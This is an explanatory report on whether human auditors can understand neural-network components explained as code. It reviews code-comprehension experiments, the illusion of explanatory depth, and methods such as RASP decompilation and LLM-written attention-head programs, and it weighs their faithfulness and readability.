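# Whether human overseers can understand neural networks explained as code

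## What would it mean to understand a program that explains a neural network?

A neural network is a large mathematical function. It takes in numbers that stand for something, such as the words of a sentence or the pixels of a photograph. It transforms them in many successive layers, mostly by multiplying and adding, and puts out numbers that people read as an answer. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. A training procedure, not a person, sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs come close to what the engineers want. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Chatbots run on language models, and the large models have many billions of weights.

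Anyone with access to a model's weights can print them, but the printout doesn't explain how the model works. Each line of an ordinary program was written for a purpose that a reader can ask about, whereas a single weight has no such purpose. Yet somebody has to decide whether the model is fit to use. Testing shows them how it behaves on the inputs they thought to try. A readable account of how the model works might also give them some idea of what it will do on inputs that nobody has tried, and why.

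Some researchers describe parts of networks as short programs. A code-form explanation is a runnable program meant to describe what a network, or part of one, computes. An auditor is the person who must judge a model by reading these explanations.

The attention head is one part of a neural network that lends itself to explanation as code. It controls how much each word in a text draws on other words. For every word, the head scores that word and all the words before it, then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. In "the cat sat down", the shares for "sat" might be 0.90 for "cat", 0.06 for "the" and 0.04 for "sat" itself. The full table of shares is the head's attention pattern. A large model contains thousands of heads, each with its own weights.

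Suppose a researcher studies one head's patterns and notices that nearly every word draws on the word just before it. "Attend to the previous word" then becomes five lines of Python:

```python
def attend(words):
    source = {}
    for i in range(len(words)):
        source[i] = max(i - 1, 0)
    return source
```

Python counts positions from 0, so `i - 1` is the position of the preceding word. `max` takes the larger of two numbers, which matters only for the first word. It has no word before it, so it draws on itself.

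### Matching the network and grasping the program

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network does. This program is only approximately faithful to the head, which gave "cat" a share of 0.90, while the program in effect gives it everything. The head may also behave differently after a full stop, which the program doesn't account for. Researchers can check for such differences without a human reader by running the program and the network on the same texts and comparing the results.

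Comprehension is how well a reader can work out what the code does. A researcher can measure it without the network, by asking a person to complete a task using the five lines of code.

A program that is faithful to a head isn't necessarily one that readers can understand, or vice versa. A reader may understand every line of an unfaithful program and still be wrong about how the head works. A table of ten thousand special cases might match the head perfectly and still be incomprehensible to every reader. An auditor needs a faithful program and a correct understanding of it, and a high faithfulness score is not evidence that the auditor has understood the program.

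### What the auditor needs to be able to do

"Understanding" is too vague a word to test, so it helps to ask what an auditor would use it for. An auditor needs to predict the output on a new input, find faults, judge whether the behaviour is acceptable, and foresee the effects of a change. A reader can manage one of these tasks and fail at another, even when the program is only five lines long.

Correctly predicting what a program does is evidence of understanding it, but how strong that evidence is depends on which input the examiner picks. If "cat" comes just before "sat", a reader who has skimmed the code and noticed the phrase "previous word" will correctly predict that "sat" draws on "cat". The same reader may not be able to say what the first word draws on, because that depends on a `max` they skipped.

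If the `0` in the fourth line is changed to a `1`, a careful reader can trace the line and correctly report that the first word now draws on the second, but may still not notice that anything is wrong. To see the fault, the reader has to know that in a model that produces text from left to right, a word cannot draw on a later one. That fact appears nowhere in the code. A reader can therefore predict what the code does from the code alone, but also needs some idea of what it should do to find its faults.

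Judging whether a program's behavior is acceptable requires knowing even more about the rest of the network. A head that looks at the previous word is unobjectionable in itself, but it might help a model finish a proverb or recite a stranger's phone number, depending on what the rest of the network does. An auditor who understood the head's five lines of code perfectly would still have no basis for calling it acceptable or unacceptable.

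Predicting the effect of changing the program is easier than predicting the effect of changing the model, and the two are easy to confuse. If someone edits `i - 1` to `i - 2` in the program, a competent reader can work out that the first three words will all draw on the first. But the program doesn't help a reader predict what happens if an engineer removes the head from the model, which is usually the change an auditor cares about. Other heads may do the same job, in which case the model might behave much as before.

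### How researchers measure comprehension

Experimenters can't observe comprehension directly, so they set a task that they hope only a reader who understood the code could do. Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner (2022), in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, collected 95 experiments published between 1979 and 2019 and recorded what readers had to do in each. No two had the same design. Most did not clearly define comprehension, so by default it meant success at the task.

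The table gives their counts for the main tasks. The last column adds an interpretation that is not part of their study, pairing each task with the closest auditor's need. Some experiments fall in more than one row.

| Task set for the reader | Experiments (of 95) | Nearest need of an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about the code | 33 | Depends on the questions |
| Work out the output for an input | 26 | Predicting output |
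| Summarise the code | 22 | Judging behaviour, in part |
| Rate how comprehensible the code is | 10 | None directly |
| Find a bug | 7 | Finding a fault |
| Recall the code from memory | 7 | None directly |
| Extend or restructure the code | 5 | Foreseeing the effect of a change |
| Say whether the code is correct | 1 | Finding a fault |

The question in the bottom row, "Is this right?", is central to an auditor's job, but only one experiment in forty years used it as the test. Wyrich and colleagues also found that all 95 experiments studied what helps, hinders or goes along with comprehension, and none studied what it leads to. This research has therefore barely examined whether people who understand code better then make better decisions about it. The median experiment had 34 participants, and most of the readers were not the sort of people one would hire as auditors. In just over half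 of the experiments, all of them were students.

Some of the tasks are weak tests of code comprehension. Recall tasks are based on an old observation that chess experts memorise meaningful positions better than random ones. But a person can be able to recite code or know what it is for without being able to do both. Wyrich and colleagues object to bug-fixing because it measures problem-solving skill along with comprehension, so a failure is hard to interpret.

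A subtler weakness of output prediction is that a reader with the code in view can step through it one instruction at a time, as a machine would, and never form an idea of the whole. Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, sorts tasks by the level of understanding they require and calls this one interpretation. He counts output prediction as comprehension only if the experimenter takes the code away before asking for the output, because the reader must then already have some idea of what the code does. He also warns that participants tend to do as little as the task allows, and that they can find some kinds of bug by scanning for a familiar pattern, without knowing what the function does.

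Experimenters usually record whether the answer was right, how long it took, or both. The two measures can give different results. Feitelson describes an experiment on loops, the part of a program that repeats a step. Readers were a little slower on loops that counted down instead of up, but they made more mistakes on loops that started or stopped at an unusual place. The suggested interpretation is that time reflects difficulty, while errors reflect surprise. Surprising code is more dangerous for an auditor because it can lead to a wrong answer without slowing the reader down.

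In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) tested which measures of code comprehension deserve the most trust. They asked five professional engineers to rank eight methods from real Java projects, each 18 to 22 lines long, from easiest to hardest to understand. The engineers ranked the methods alone, ranked them again after reading one another's anonymous reasons, and then debated the remaining disagreements in an online forum. By the end they agreed closely, though not completely. The researchers then collected 14 measures while 44 students worked through the same methods, and used each measure to produce a separate ranking of the eight.

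Arvan and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of items in the same order and −1 when they put every pair in opposite orders. The time students took to predict an output had the highest tau, 0.86, which means roughly two of the 28 pairs formed by the eight methods were out of order. The time they took to write a summary had a tau of 0.71. Tau was 0.64 for students' ratings of the task's difficulty and 0.50 for their ratings of the code's difficulty. It was lowest, at −0.37, for correctness on questions about the surface of the code, such as whether a certain constant appears in a conditional expression in a method that checks project names. If anything, students did better on these questions where the code was harder.

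With only eight methods, just the top five measures reached statistical significance, and the rankings in the middle of the table could easily change in a repeat. A more basic limit is that the study shows which measures reveal how hard a piece of code is, averaged over many readers, but not which measure reveals whether a particular reader has understood it. A single auditor may answer slowly because they are confused or because they are careful. The students also had the code in front of them throughout, so Feitelson would class the winning task as interpretation. The task is useful for choosing the more readable of two programs, but rather poor for certifying that a reader has understood one.

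### The illusion of explanatory depth

Self-rating needs separate treatment because it is the only measure that auditors apply to themselves. They stop reading when they feel they have understood, so if that feeling is unreliable, they stop too early.

The best-known evidence that it is unreliable comes from the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who described the "illusion of explanatory depth" in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same effect, describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, including can openers and zippers. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations for four of these, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they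 rated their understanding again.

Across several variations of this procedure, people rated themselves lower after trying to explain than before. Overconfidence alone would not explain the whole pattern, because ratings dropped more for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) reports that the original studies found no illusion for procedures.

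A falling rating is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because it compares one opinion with another, and people often give a lower answer the second time they rate something, whatever happens in between. In two of the three experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (with 327 and 264 participants), Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) addressed this by adding groups who explained nothing. Explaining still lowered the ratings, but it also lowered them for things that people had not explained. For example, people who had struggled to explain how a zipper works then claimed less knowledge of how snow forms. So part of the drop may be a general loss of confidence and not the discovery of a particular gap. An auditor who has to explain one program aloud may well become more modest about their understanding of all of them, which is useful but does not show which ones they have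 misread.

Researchers still disagree about why people overrate their understanding. Meyers and colleagues list several possible causes, including that people attend to a device's visible parts and neglect the hidden ones, or mistake knowing what it does for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* proposes that "How does this work?" often means "How do I operate it?", and that people may answer this easier question without noticing the switch. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that trust in a source can strengthen the illusion, when readers assume that its shallow explanation is deep.

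Rozenblit and Keil studied household devices and the like, not code, and their result does not transfer to programs in any simple way. A program is a procedure with every step on the page, and they found no illusion of understanding for procedures. By that reasoning, readers of the five lines above should be able to judge fairly whether they can follow them. But a code-form explanation is also a claim about a mechanism, and the code does not show most of that mechanism: the weights that produce the pattern, the texts on which the head does something else, and the parts of the network that use the result. Someone who can follow `max(i - 1, 0)` may feel that they understand the head. If the older findings carry over at all, an illusion is most likely in the step from the code to the network. Readers may also misjudge their understanding of the code itself, since readers of formal rules have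 proved overconfident about what those rules mean.

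## How are such programs made, and how closely do they match the network?

Researchers make code-form explanations in several ways, and how faithful a program is depends a good deal on what they try to match. In an early attempt, *Programs as Black-Box Explanations*, Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin (2016) matched only a model's answers near one input. To explain a prediction about a hospital patient, for instance, they made many slightly altered copies of the patient's record and collected the model's answer to each. They then searched for a short program that gave the same answers, giving the most weight to the copies most like the original. The search allowed expressions of fewer than eight parts, without loops or variables.

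A program of this sort describes how the model's answers vary among patients similar to a given one. It can do so correctly even if it has nothing in common with the model's own calculation. In one example, the model was simple enough to check by eye, yet the program was only almost correct, because it held only for living patients.

### Programs from small networks

Later work tried to match the calculation itself. The language models behind chatbots are transformers, which alternate attention heads with feed-forward layers that process each word separately. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, modified the transformer so that it could learn only computations that translate exactly into Python. Their version kept what it computed about each word in separate named variables, whereas an ordinary transformer blends it all into one long list of numbers. Each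 head had to follow a rule such as "from position 3, look at position 2", and each feed-forward layer had to be a lookup table.

Training works by small adjustments, which can't be made to all-or-nothing choices, so the network began with mixtures of the options. Training then gradually narrowed each mixture to one option, and a fixed procedure converted the resulting network into a Python program with the same outputs.

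However, the program matches the network only after sharpening. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) tested an addition network partway through training, when it still used mixtures. At that point, the network got 90.50% of complete answers right, but the program they extracted from it got 14.16% right.

Friedman and colleagues' programs match their networks exactly, but this exactness reduced accuracy and, less predictably, readability. The programs exceeded 99% accuracy on five of seven small tasks but reached only 75.69% on ranking letters by frequency. In the hardest setting, their accuracy was more than 50 points below that of a standard transformer. One program sorted sequences of up to eight symbols, including the start and end markers. A programmer would do that in one line of Python, but the learned program took about 300 lines,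 not counting a table of weights, and combined many rules of thumb. One attention head, for example, checked for a 1 when filling the early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones. Friedman and colleagues describe their programs as easy to interpret, but concede in their closing discussion that one might doubt whether programs are "actually easier to understand", especially large ones.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) extracts programs from recurrent networks after training, without changing the networks' design. Recurrent networks read an input one item at a time and carry a memory forward. The paper's method, MIPS, looks for the smallest network that solves a task perfectly and then examines the states its memory passes through. In a network that adds binary numbers, the states form four clusters, as they would if the memory stored two yes-or-no facts: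 whether the digit to write down is a one, and whether to carry a one. Once the states have such labels, MIPS lists how each state leads to the next, searches for short formulas that reproduce the list, and puts them into a Python loop. The program for binary addition uses the method children learn for adding on paper.

MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already discarded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so in all 30 failures the network worked but MIPS did not produce a fully correct program from it. Sometimes the network's states were too spread out for MIPS to assign the right whole numbers to them. On other tasks, such as finding the majority digit, the network used a continuous quantity, which has no separate states to label.

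One network's task was to add up the last five numbers in a list. Two programs extracted from it are equally faithful and give the same correct sums, but one is easier to read. Without a clean-up of the network's weights, extraction gave a program with steps such as `next_a = -b+c+190` and starting values that included 198 and 483. With the clean-up, it gave a program that stores the last five numbers and adds them.

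### Decompiling a transformer into RASP

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extended the extraction of programs from trained networks to standard transformers. They trained small transformers, with at most four layers, each on a single task such as sorting a list or copying a string. RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. In their dialect, `select` gives every pair of positions a score, and `aggregate` converts the scores into weights and takes a weighted average of the values stored at those positions. Another operation transforms each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does, and `project` turns a variable into scores for the possible outputs.

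Their method begins with an exact rewriting. A transformer of this type first represents a word as the sum of two lists of numbers, one for which word it is and one for where it stands. A head scores a pair of words by multiplying one sum by the other, with some learned weights in between. Leaving the weights out, the brackets open as they do in school algebra:

(word₁ + place₁) × (word₂ + place₂) = word₁ × word₂ + word₁ × place₂ + place₁ × word₂ + place₁ × place₂

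Each of the four products becomes a `select` line whose meaning a person can state, such as how strongly any position draws on the one before it. Huang and colleagues prove that converting every layer this way gives a program that computes exactly what the network does.

The proof that the rewriting works has one condition, which is that a fixed scaling can replace layer normalisation without changing the model's behaviour. Layer normalisation rescales each list of numbers according to how spread out the list is.

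The exact program is usually far too long to read. Even for a one-layer model with four heads, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, it takes 56 lines. The model starts with two variables, word and place. Each head needs four `select` lines and two `aggregate` lines, so the four heads need 24. The heads add eight variables to the original two, and the feed-forward layer takes a line for each of those ten and produces ten more. The program then needs 20 `project` lines, one for each variable, plus a line for a constant and a line for the prediction.

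Each additional layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, and the number of `select` lines grows with the square of the number of variables. In a four-layer model with four heads per layer, the last layer starts with 2,000 variables, so each of its heads needs 2,000 × 2,000 `select` lines. Those four heads account for 16 million of the 16,201,616 lines in the full translation.

The next step, causal pruning, removes whatever makes little difference to the output. Huang and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each connection in the network. When a gate is closed, a constant replaces the information that would have passed through it. They then train the gates to keep the outputs close to the original model's while leaving as few gates open as possible. To avoid writing out the millions of lines, they prune the connections between whole components first and expand only what remains.

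The remaining code still contains tables of learned numbers. The last step is to replace these tables, where possible, with primitives, which are ready-made operations with a plain meaning, such as "the same word" or "the position just before". A replacement stays if the program still matches the model. In the programs that Huang and colleagues publish, primitives replaced 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the feed-forward ones. To understand the rest, a person has to study a heat map or a set of sample inputs and outputs. In the sorting program, for example, the heat map for one `select` line is darkest where the second number is slightly larger than the first. The reader has to infer from this that the model selects the next number in order.

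Huang and colleagues measure the result by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program makes the same prediction as the model at every position that counts. They treat decompilation as successful if some version of the program reaches 90%, and they report the shortest version that does. They say they chose this threshold by common sense. The measure is strict in that one symbol that differs from the model's in a long answer makes the whole input a mismatch, but a program can still pass if it disagrees with the model on one input in ten. The programs they extracted averaged 95%.

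For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the 56-line translation and the 16,201,616-line translation both shrink to three lines, none of which is a `select` line. The first line gives every character in the string an equal share of attention, which measures how common each character is. The second turns those proportions into scores, and the third makes the prediction from the scores. For the string "abbcb", ignoring the start and end markers, the proportions are 0.2 for "a", 0.6 for "b" and 0.2 for "c", so the answer is "b".

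This is as good as code-form explanations currently get. The program is short, covers the whole network, and describes a method that anyone can follow. Huang and colleagues also got the same program each of the ten times they trained the one-layer model from different random starting points, even though pruning left seven different sets of connections.

That stability is a drawback for an auditor who wants to change the model, because the program does not show which heads carry out the computation. A good match also does not prove that the program is the only correct account. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that researchers have no precise notion of a valid interpretation. They add that one algorithm can correspond to several mechanisms in a network, and one mechanism to several algorithms.

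### The models that resisted decompilation

Huang and colleagues trained models on eleven algorithmic tasks with inputs of up to 50 symbols, then tested them on inputs of up to 150. The results largely predicted whether they could extract a program. On eight tasks, at least one model handled the longer inputs, and they decompiled a model for each of those tasks. On the other three, no model handled the longer inputs and decompilation failed. Those three tasks were copying strings with repeated symbols, adding binary numbers, and deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s.

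They also tried 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as correctly nested brackets. Models for 14 of these worked on longer inputs, but only nine of the 14 could be decompiled into a program. The other five scored 100% even on the longest inputs but could not be decompiled, because no fixed scaling could replace their layer normalisation. One of the five checked brackets nested up to three deep. The models for depths of two and four were both decompiled, so task difficulty can't explain the failure.

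Huang and colleagues tested whether the other failures arose because the program had to reproduce the model's poor performance on long inputs as well as its good performance on short ones. They took six models that were almost perfect on short inputs and poor on the longest, and required the program to match the model only on short inputs. Three of the six then decompiled. These three programs could not explain why the models broke down on longer inputs, because they did not match the models there.

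Huang and colleagues regard these failures as a finding about transformers. In their view, a model that cannot handle longer inputs has probably learned a patchwork of heuristics that no short program can reproduce. They may well be right, but this is a problem for auditors, who have the most reason to worry about such models. A failed decompilation might serve as a warning sign, but it would also have flagged the five formal-language models that performed their task perfectly.

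Huang and colleagues did not apply the method to a general language model. They think a simple RASP program is unlikely to describe such a model as a whole because its training text is so varied, but they suggest that the model may contain smaller programs for particular tasks.

### Python for 1,664 attention heads

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) handles general language models by approximating one attention head at a time instead of reproducing the whole network exactly. Another language model wrote the explanations. They cover all 1,664 heads in four models: 144 in BERT-base, 144 in GPT-2 small, 704 in TinyLlama-1.1B and 672 in Llama-3B. These models are small by current standards, and the largest has about three billion weights.

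The researchers first ran each model on TinyStories, a collection of texts in simple language, and recorded every head's attention pattern. They wrote out the strongest 2.5% of the weights as text, showing which word drew on which and how strongly. They gave this summary to Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, and asked for a Python function that takes a sentence and returns the head's whole pattern. They suggested looking for patterns based on position, such as the previous word, on grammar, such as the main word of a phrase, or on both.

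A function that didn't run scored zero. For each function that ran, Hayes and colleagues compared the predicted patterns with the real ones, showed Claude the sentences where the predictions were best and worst, and asked for one revision. They kept whichever version scored higher on held-back sentences. The program library cost about $150 and came from fewer than 4,000 candidates.

The score they used throughout is intersection over union, or IoU. If A is the real attention pattern and Â the predicted one, with a weight for each pair of words i and j, then

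IoU = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

The calculation adds up the smaller of the two weights for every pair, adds up the larger ones separately, and divides the first total by the second. If a head gives three words weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program gives all the weight to the first word, the result is 0.7 divided by 1.3, or about 0.54.

| | First word | Second word | Third word | Total |
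|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real weight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Predicted weight | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Larger of the two | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The IoU is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54, even though the program put 70% of the attention in the right place. The score is lower than 70% because IoU counts each misplaced share twice, once where it should have been and once where the program put it. An IoU of 0.69 means that about 82% of the attention is in the right place, and 0.61 means about 76%. The "previous word" program from the earlier example has an IoU of 0.90/1.10, or 0.82, for the word "sat".

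Every word in a text counts equally towards the score, so a program can score well while missing something the head rarely does.

### How good is the fit?

Hayes and colleagues scored each head twice, once using the program that Claude had written for that head and once using the best-fitting program in the library, whichever head Claude had written it for. The table gives the averages they report.

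| Model | Best program, main text | Best program, appendix | Program written for the head, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3B | 0.79 | – | – |

The two columns for the best program do not match, and Hayes and colleagues do not explain why. Their abstract gives a median of up to 70%, but a median is a different kind of average. Their main text reports that using the best program instead of the head's own raises the mean by 0.15 for GPT-2 and 0.39 for TinyLlama. Those gains match the appendix, so the lower figures are probably safer to quote.

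Hayes and colleagues also suggest that heads become easier to describe as models grow, citing the rise in average score from 0.69 to 0.79. But in their appendix they call Llama-3B's scores generally moderate and contrast them with stronger matches in GPT-2, which is hard to reconcile with Llama-3B's average being 0.10 higher. The trend needs better evidence than three models and inconsistent averages.

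Of the four models, the match was worst for BERT, in which words can also draw on later words. Most of its heads scored low. In every model, the programs still beat simple baselines, such as spreading attention evenly or picking a word at random. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial fraction of heads score below 0.60 and that many of the high-scoring programs are not very complex. In GPT-2, for instance, a large share of the well-matched heads put most of their attention on the first word of the text.

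Another head's program fitted better than the head's own for 138 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 (95.8%) and 703 of the 704 in TinyLlama (99.9%). Hayes and colleagues did not run the comparison for Llama-3B. They take this to mean that some programs are general enough to describe many heads, which is plausible if many heads do much the same thing.

But it also means that the program Claude wrote from a head's own data usually matched that head less well than a program written for a different head. An auditor who looks up a head in the library will nearly always find a program that Claude wrote about another one, with any names and docstrings chosen to suit that other head.

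### Running the model on programs

While the model was running, Hayes and colleagues replaced the heads' real patterns with the ones the programs predicted, starting with the heads whose programs had the highest IoU. They then measured how much worse the model performed, mainly using perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next word. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

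Replacing 25% of the attention heads with programs raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, which would take a perplexity of 10 to 11.6. The conditions were favourable, because the replaced heads were the easiest quarter to imitate and the test texts came from the same collection that Claude had worked from.

The result means little without a comparison to deleting the heads, because language models often have heads that contribute almost nothing. A program can replace such a head without harm and still describe it wrongly. Hayes and colleagues therefore deleted the same heads in the same order. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deletion raised perplexity more than replacement did at every level they tested. In TinyLlama, the two effects were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been deleted or replaced. The researchers suspect that the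 first heads in the order were mostly attention sinks, which direct their attention to the first word and do little else.

Replacing heads with programs of the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. The choice of program therefore matters a great deal, but a program can easily outperform one of the wrong category, since a head that attends to the wrong tokens can do more harm than a missing one.

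Hayes and colleagues also gave the models six multiple-choice tests of science and everyday reasoning. They report that they could replace 30 to 40% of heads with programs without significantly lowering the scores. Here too, deleting the heads gave nearly the same scores as replacing them, until about half the heads were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Up to those points, the scores cannot show whether the programs describe the heads well.

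Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method can almost completely capture the function of up to 30 to 40% of heads. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B show that the programs contain information about what heads do, but for many of the heads in that 30 to 40%, the tests show only that the model can work without them.

### What the programs leave out

The programs in the library predict which words a head draws on, but not what information it passes on from them. If a program predicts that a head attends to the previous word, the reader still doesn't know whether the head passes on the word itself, its part of speech or something harder to name. When Hayes and colleagues put programs into a running model, the original weights still determined what each head passed on. The feed-forward layers also stayed neural, and nothing in the library describes them.

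The programs also work from the sentence itself, whereas a real head works from the output of earlier layers. A program that directs each verb's attention to its subject may predict the pattern well without showing how the model identified the subject, which may happen several layers earlier. Claude could also use spaCy, a software library for analysing language, to find grammatical relations. SpaCy's grammatical analysis comes from a trained model, so a short, readable line of Python can depend on a second network that the reader knows nothing about.

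The decompiled RASP programs avoid most of this, since they cover the whole path from input to output. But so far they exist only for small models that each do one simple task.

### Has anyone tested the programs on readers?

Neither Huang and colleagues nor Hayes and colleagues report an experiment with human readers, though both call their programs interpretable or human-readable. Huang and colleagues measure faithfulness by match accuracy and also count the programs' lines. Hayes and colleagues measure faithfulness by IoU, perplexity and test scores.

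User studies have been missing since the earliest work on this idea. Singh and colleagues planned them for future work. Friedman and colleagues analysed some of their programs themselves to support their claim that the programs were easy to interpret, and Michaud and colleagues scored theirs on whether they solved the task. With a library of 1,664 programs, it is also unclear whether anyone could read them all.

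The nearest thing to evidence about whether people can understand such programs by reading them comes from Lee and colleagues, who in October 2026 published an audit of programs made by Friedman and colleagues' method. They found wrong answers and read the code to learn where those came from. The audit was not an experiment on comprehension, since Lee and colleagues were the only readers and did not take a test of their understanding.

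One of their programs counts how often each value occurs in a short list. It got every answer right on a sample of test inputs, but when given seven copies of the number 4, it answered six. Reading the code fully explained the error. The program counted to seven correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at six because no training example had seven as an answer.

In the other, harder case, the program had to list values from most to least frequent. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it gave 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the wrong second value to a piece of code that is easy to read and correctly counts four 4s. The program then multiplies that count by learned weights and adds the result to the score of each possible answer.

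| Contribution to the second answer | Score for 3 (correct) | Score for 4 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the count of 4s | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Before the count is applied, the correct answer scores slightly higher than the wrong one. The count lowers the correct answer's score by far more than the wrong answer's, so the wrong answer ends up with the higher score. A reader who checked the counting code line by line would find nothing to correct, because the problem is in a table of weights that the code only looks up.

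Lee and colleagues then examined a program from a larger model, which they had trained on more examples with ties. It gave 4, 1, 1 for the same input, and again a correct count had shifted the scores towards a wrong answer. Each of the two programs has more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components, many of which feed into one another. Lee and colleagues could explain particular answers, but they did not work out how either program ranks its values. They are specialists, and they were reading complete programs for a toy task, extracted from networks that Friedman and colleagues had designed to be readable.

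## How do people read code, and where do they misread it?

Every reader of code has to get from single lines to the overall method. Lee and colleagues did not manage this step with their ranking programs. Researchers who study programmers describe two ways of making it. A bottom-up reader works out what each statement does, groups statements into meaningful chunks, such as "this loop adds up the list", and joins the chunks until the program makes sense. A top-down reader starts with a guess about what the program is for and looks for signs that the guess is right.

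Researchers use the term "beacons" for signs that suggest what code does, such as a telling variable name or a standard arrangement of statements. Two nested loops that swap neighbouring values will make an experienced programmer think of sorting before reading any of the comparisons. Recognising beacons saves a lot of effort. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes brain scans by Siegmund and colleagues, which showed less activation when people predicted the output of code with meaningful cues than when they had to build up its meaning statement by statement.

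Most people read top-down while the code seems familiar, and switch to reading single statements when something doesn't fit. Nguyen and colleagues connect this with a general theory of reasoning, in which people rely on quick judgement by default and think slowly and deliberately only when it fails. The weakness is that a reader who guesses wrong has no reason to slow down unless something in the code obviously contradicts the guess.

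### Code that only looks familiar

Soloway and Ehrlich ran the classic experiments on how people read code, reported in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984). They proposed that expert programmers know both plans, which are stock pieces of program such as keeping a running total, and rules of discourse, which are conventions that writers and readers share, such as the rule that a variable's name should reflect what the variable does. In the experiments, people found programs that followed these plans and conventions much easier to understand than programs that broke them.

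In one task, which Feitelson describes, programmers had to supply a missing comparison sign. The unconventional version of the program found the smallest of several numbers but stored it in a variable called `max`. A Python equivalent would look like this:

```python
def find(numbers):
    max = 1000000
    for n in numbers:
        if n __ max:
            max = n
    return max
```

A reader who trusts the name fills the gap with `>`, but only `<` makes sense. With `>`, no number below a million could replace the starting value, so the function would return 1000000 for almost any list. With `<`, if the list is 7, 3 and 9, the stored value goes from 1000000 to 7 and then to 3, the smallest number. The only clue is the starting value, which is in a line that people tend to skim.

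Feitelson thinks this was a poor test of the theory. A prominent name flatly contradicted an inconspicuous number, so programmers who answered wrongly might have had the right plan and simply fallen into a trap. That is a fair criticism of the experiment as psychology, but it matters less to an auditor, who can fall into the same trap. If the theory is right, experienced auditors are more likely to do so, because the expectations that mislead them come from experience.

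Explanations written as code can cause trouble by looking unfamiliar or by looking familiar. Some of the programs that Michaud and colleagues extracted contain steps such as `next_a = -b+c+190`, which match no plan that programmers have learned. A reader has to go through them slowly, but at least knows that they are hard. The functions that Claude wrote for Hayes and colleagues' library probably look much more like ordinary Python, with many beacons, so a reader may go through them too quickly.

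### Atoms of confusion

A small piece of code can be enough to cause a misreading. In *Understanding misunderstandings in source code* (2017), Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues looked for the smallest patterns in the programming language C that reliably cause one, and called them atoms of confusion. According to *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026), they took candidate patterns from code known to be confusing, such as winning entries in a contest for unreadable C programs.

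The researchers turned the 19 candidate patterns into 63 pairs of tiny programs, about four lines each. One program in each pair contained the pattern, and the other did the same job in a plainer way. Each of 73 participants wrote down what 84 of these programs would print. Participants counted as confused when their answer differed from the one the language's rules require. Fifteen of the patterns produced significantly more errors than their plain counterparts. In a second experiment with longer programs, 43 people again made more errors on the confusing versions.

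*Atoms of Confusion in Java* (Langhout and Aniche, 2021) repeated the work in another language with 132 students. For seven of 14 patterns, students were 2.7 to 56 times more likely to make a mistake when the pattern was present. These ratios show that the patterns cause mistakes, but they don't measure how often people make mistakes overall.

Such patterns are common in serious software. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) reports an average of one every 23 lines across 14 large C and C++ projects, including the Linux kernel. Code containing them was more likely to appear in bug fixes, yet some style guides recommend them.

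Most explanations written as code are in Python, where some of these patterns can't occur. The examples below come from a list in Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025), *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* The last column was added for this report.

| Pattern | Confusing version | Plainer version | Possible in Python? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on the order of operations | `2 - 4 / 2` | `2 - (4 / 2)` | Yes |
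| Condition stated backwards | `!(V1 - V2 < 6)` | `V1 - V2 > 5` | Yes, with `not` |
| Value set and at once replaced | `R = 3; R = 2;` | `R = 2;` | Yes |
| Changing a variable in mid-calculation | `R = 3 + V1++;` | `R = 3 + V1; V1++;` | Not in this form |
| Loop without braces | `for (_) R++; R++;` | `for (_) { R++; } R++;` | No, indentation marks the loop |

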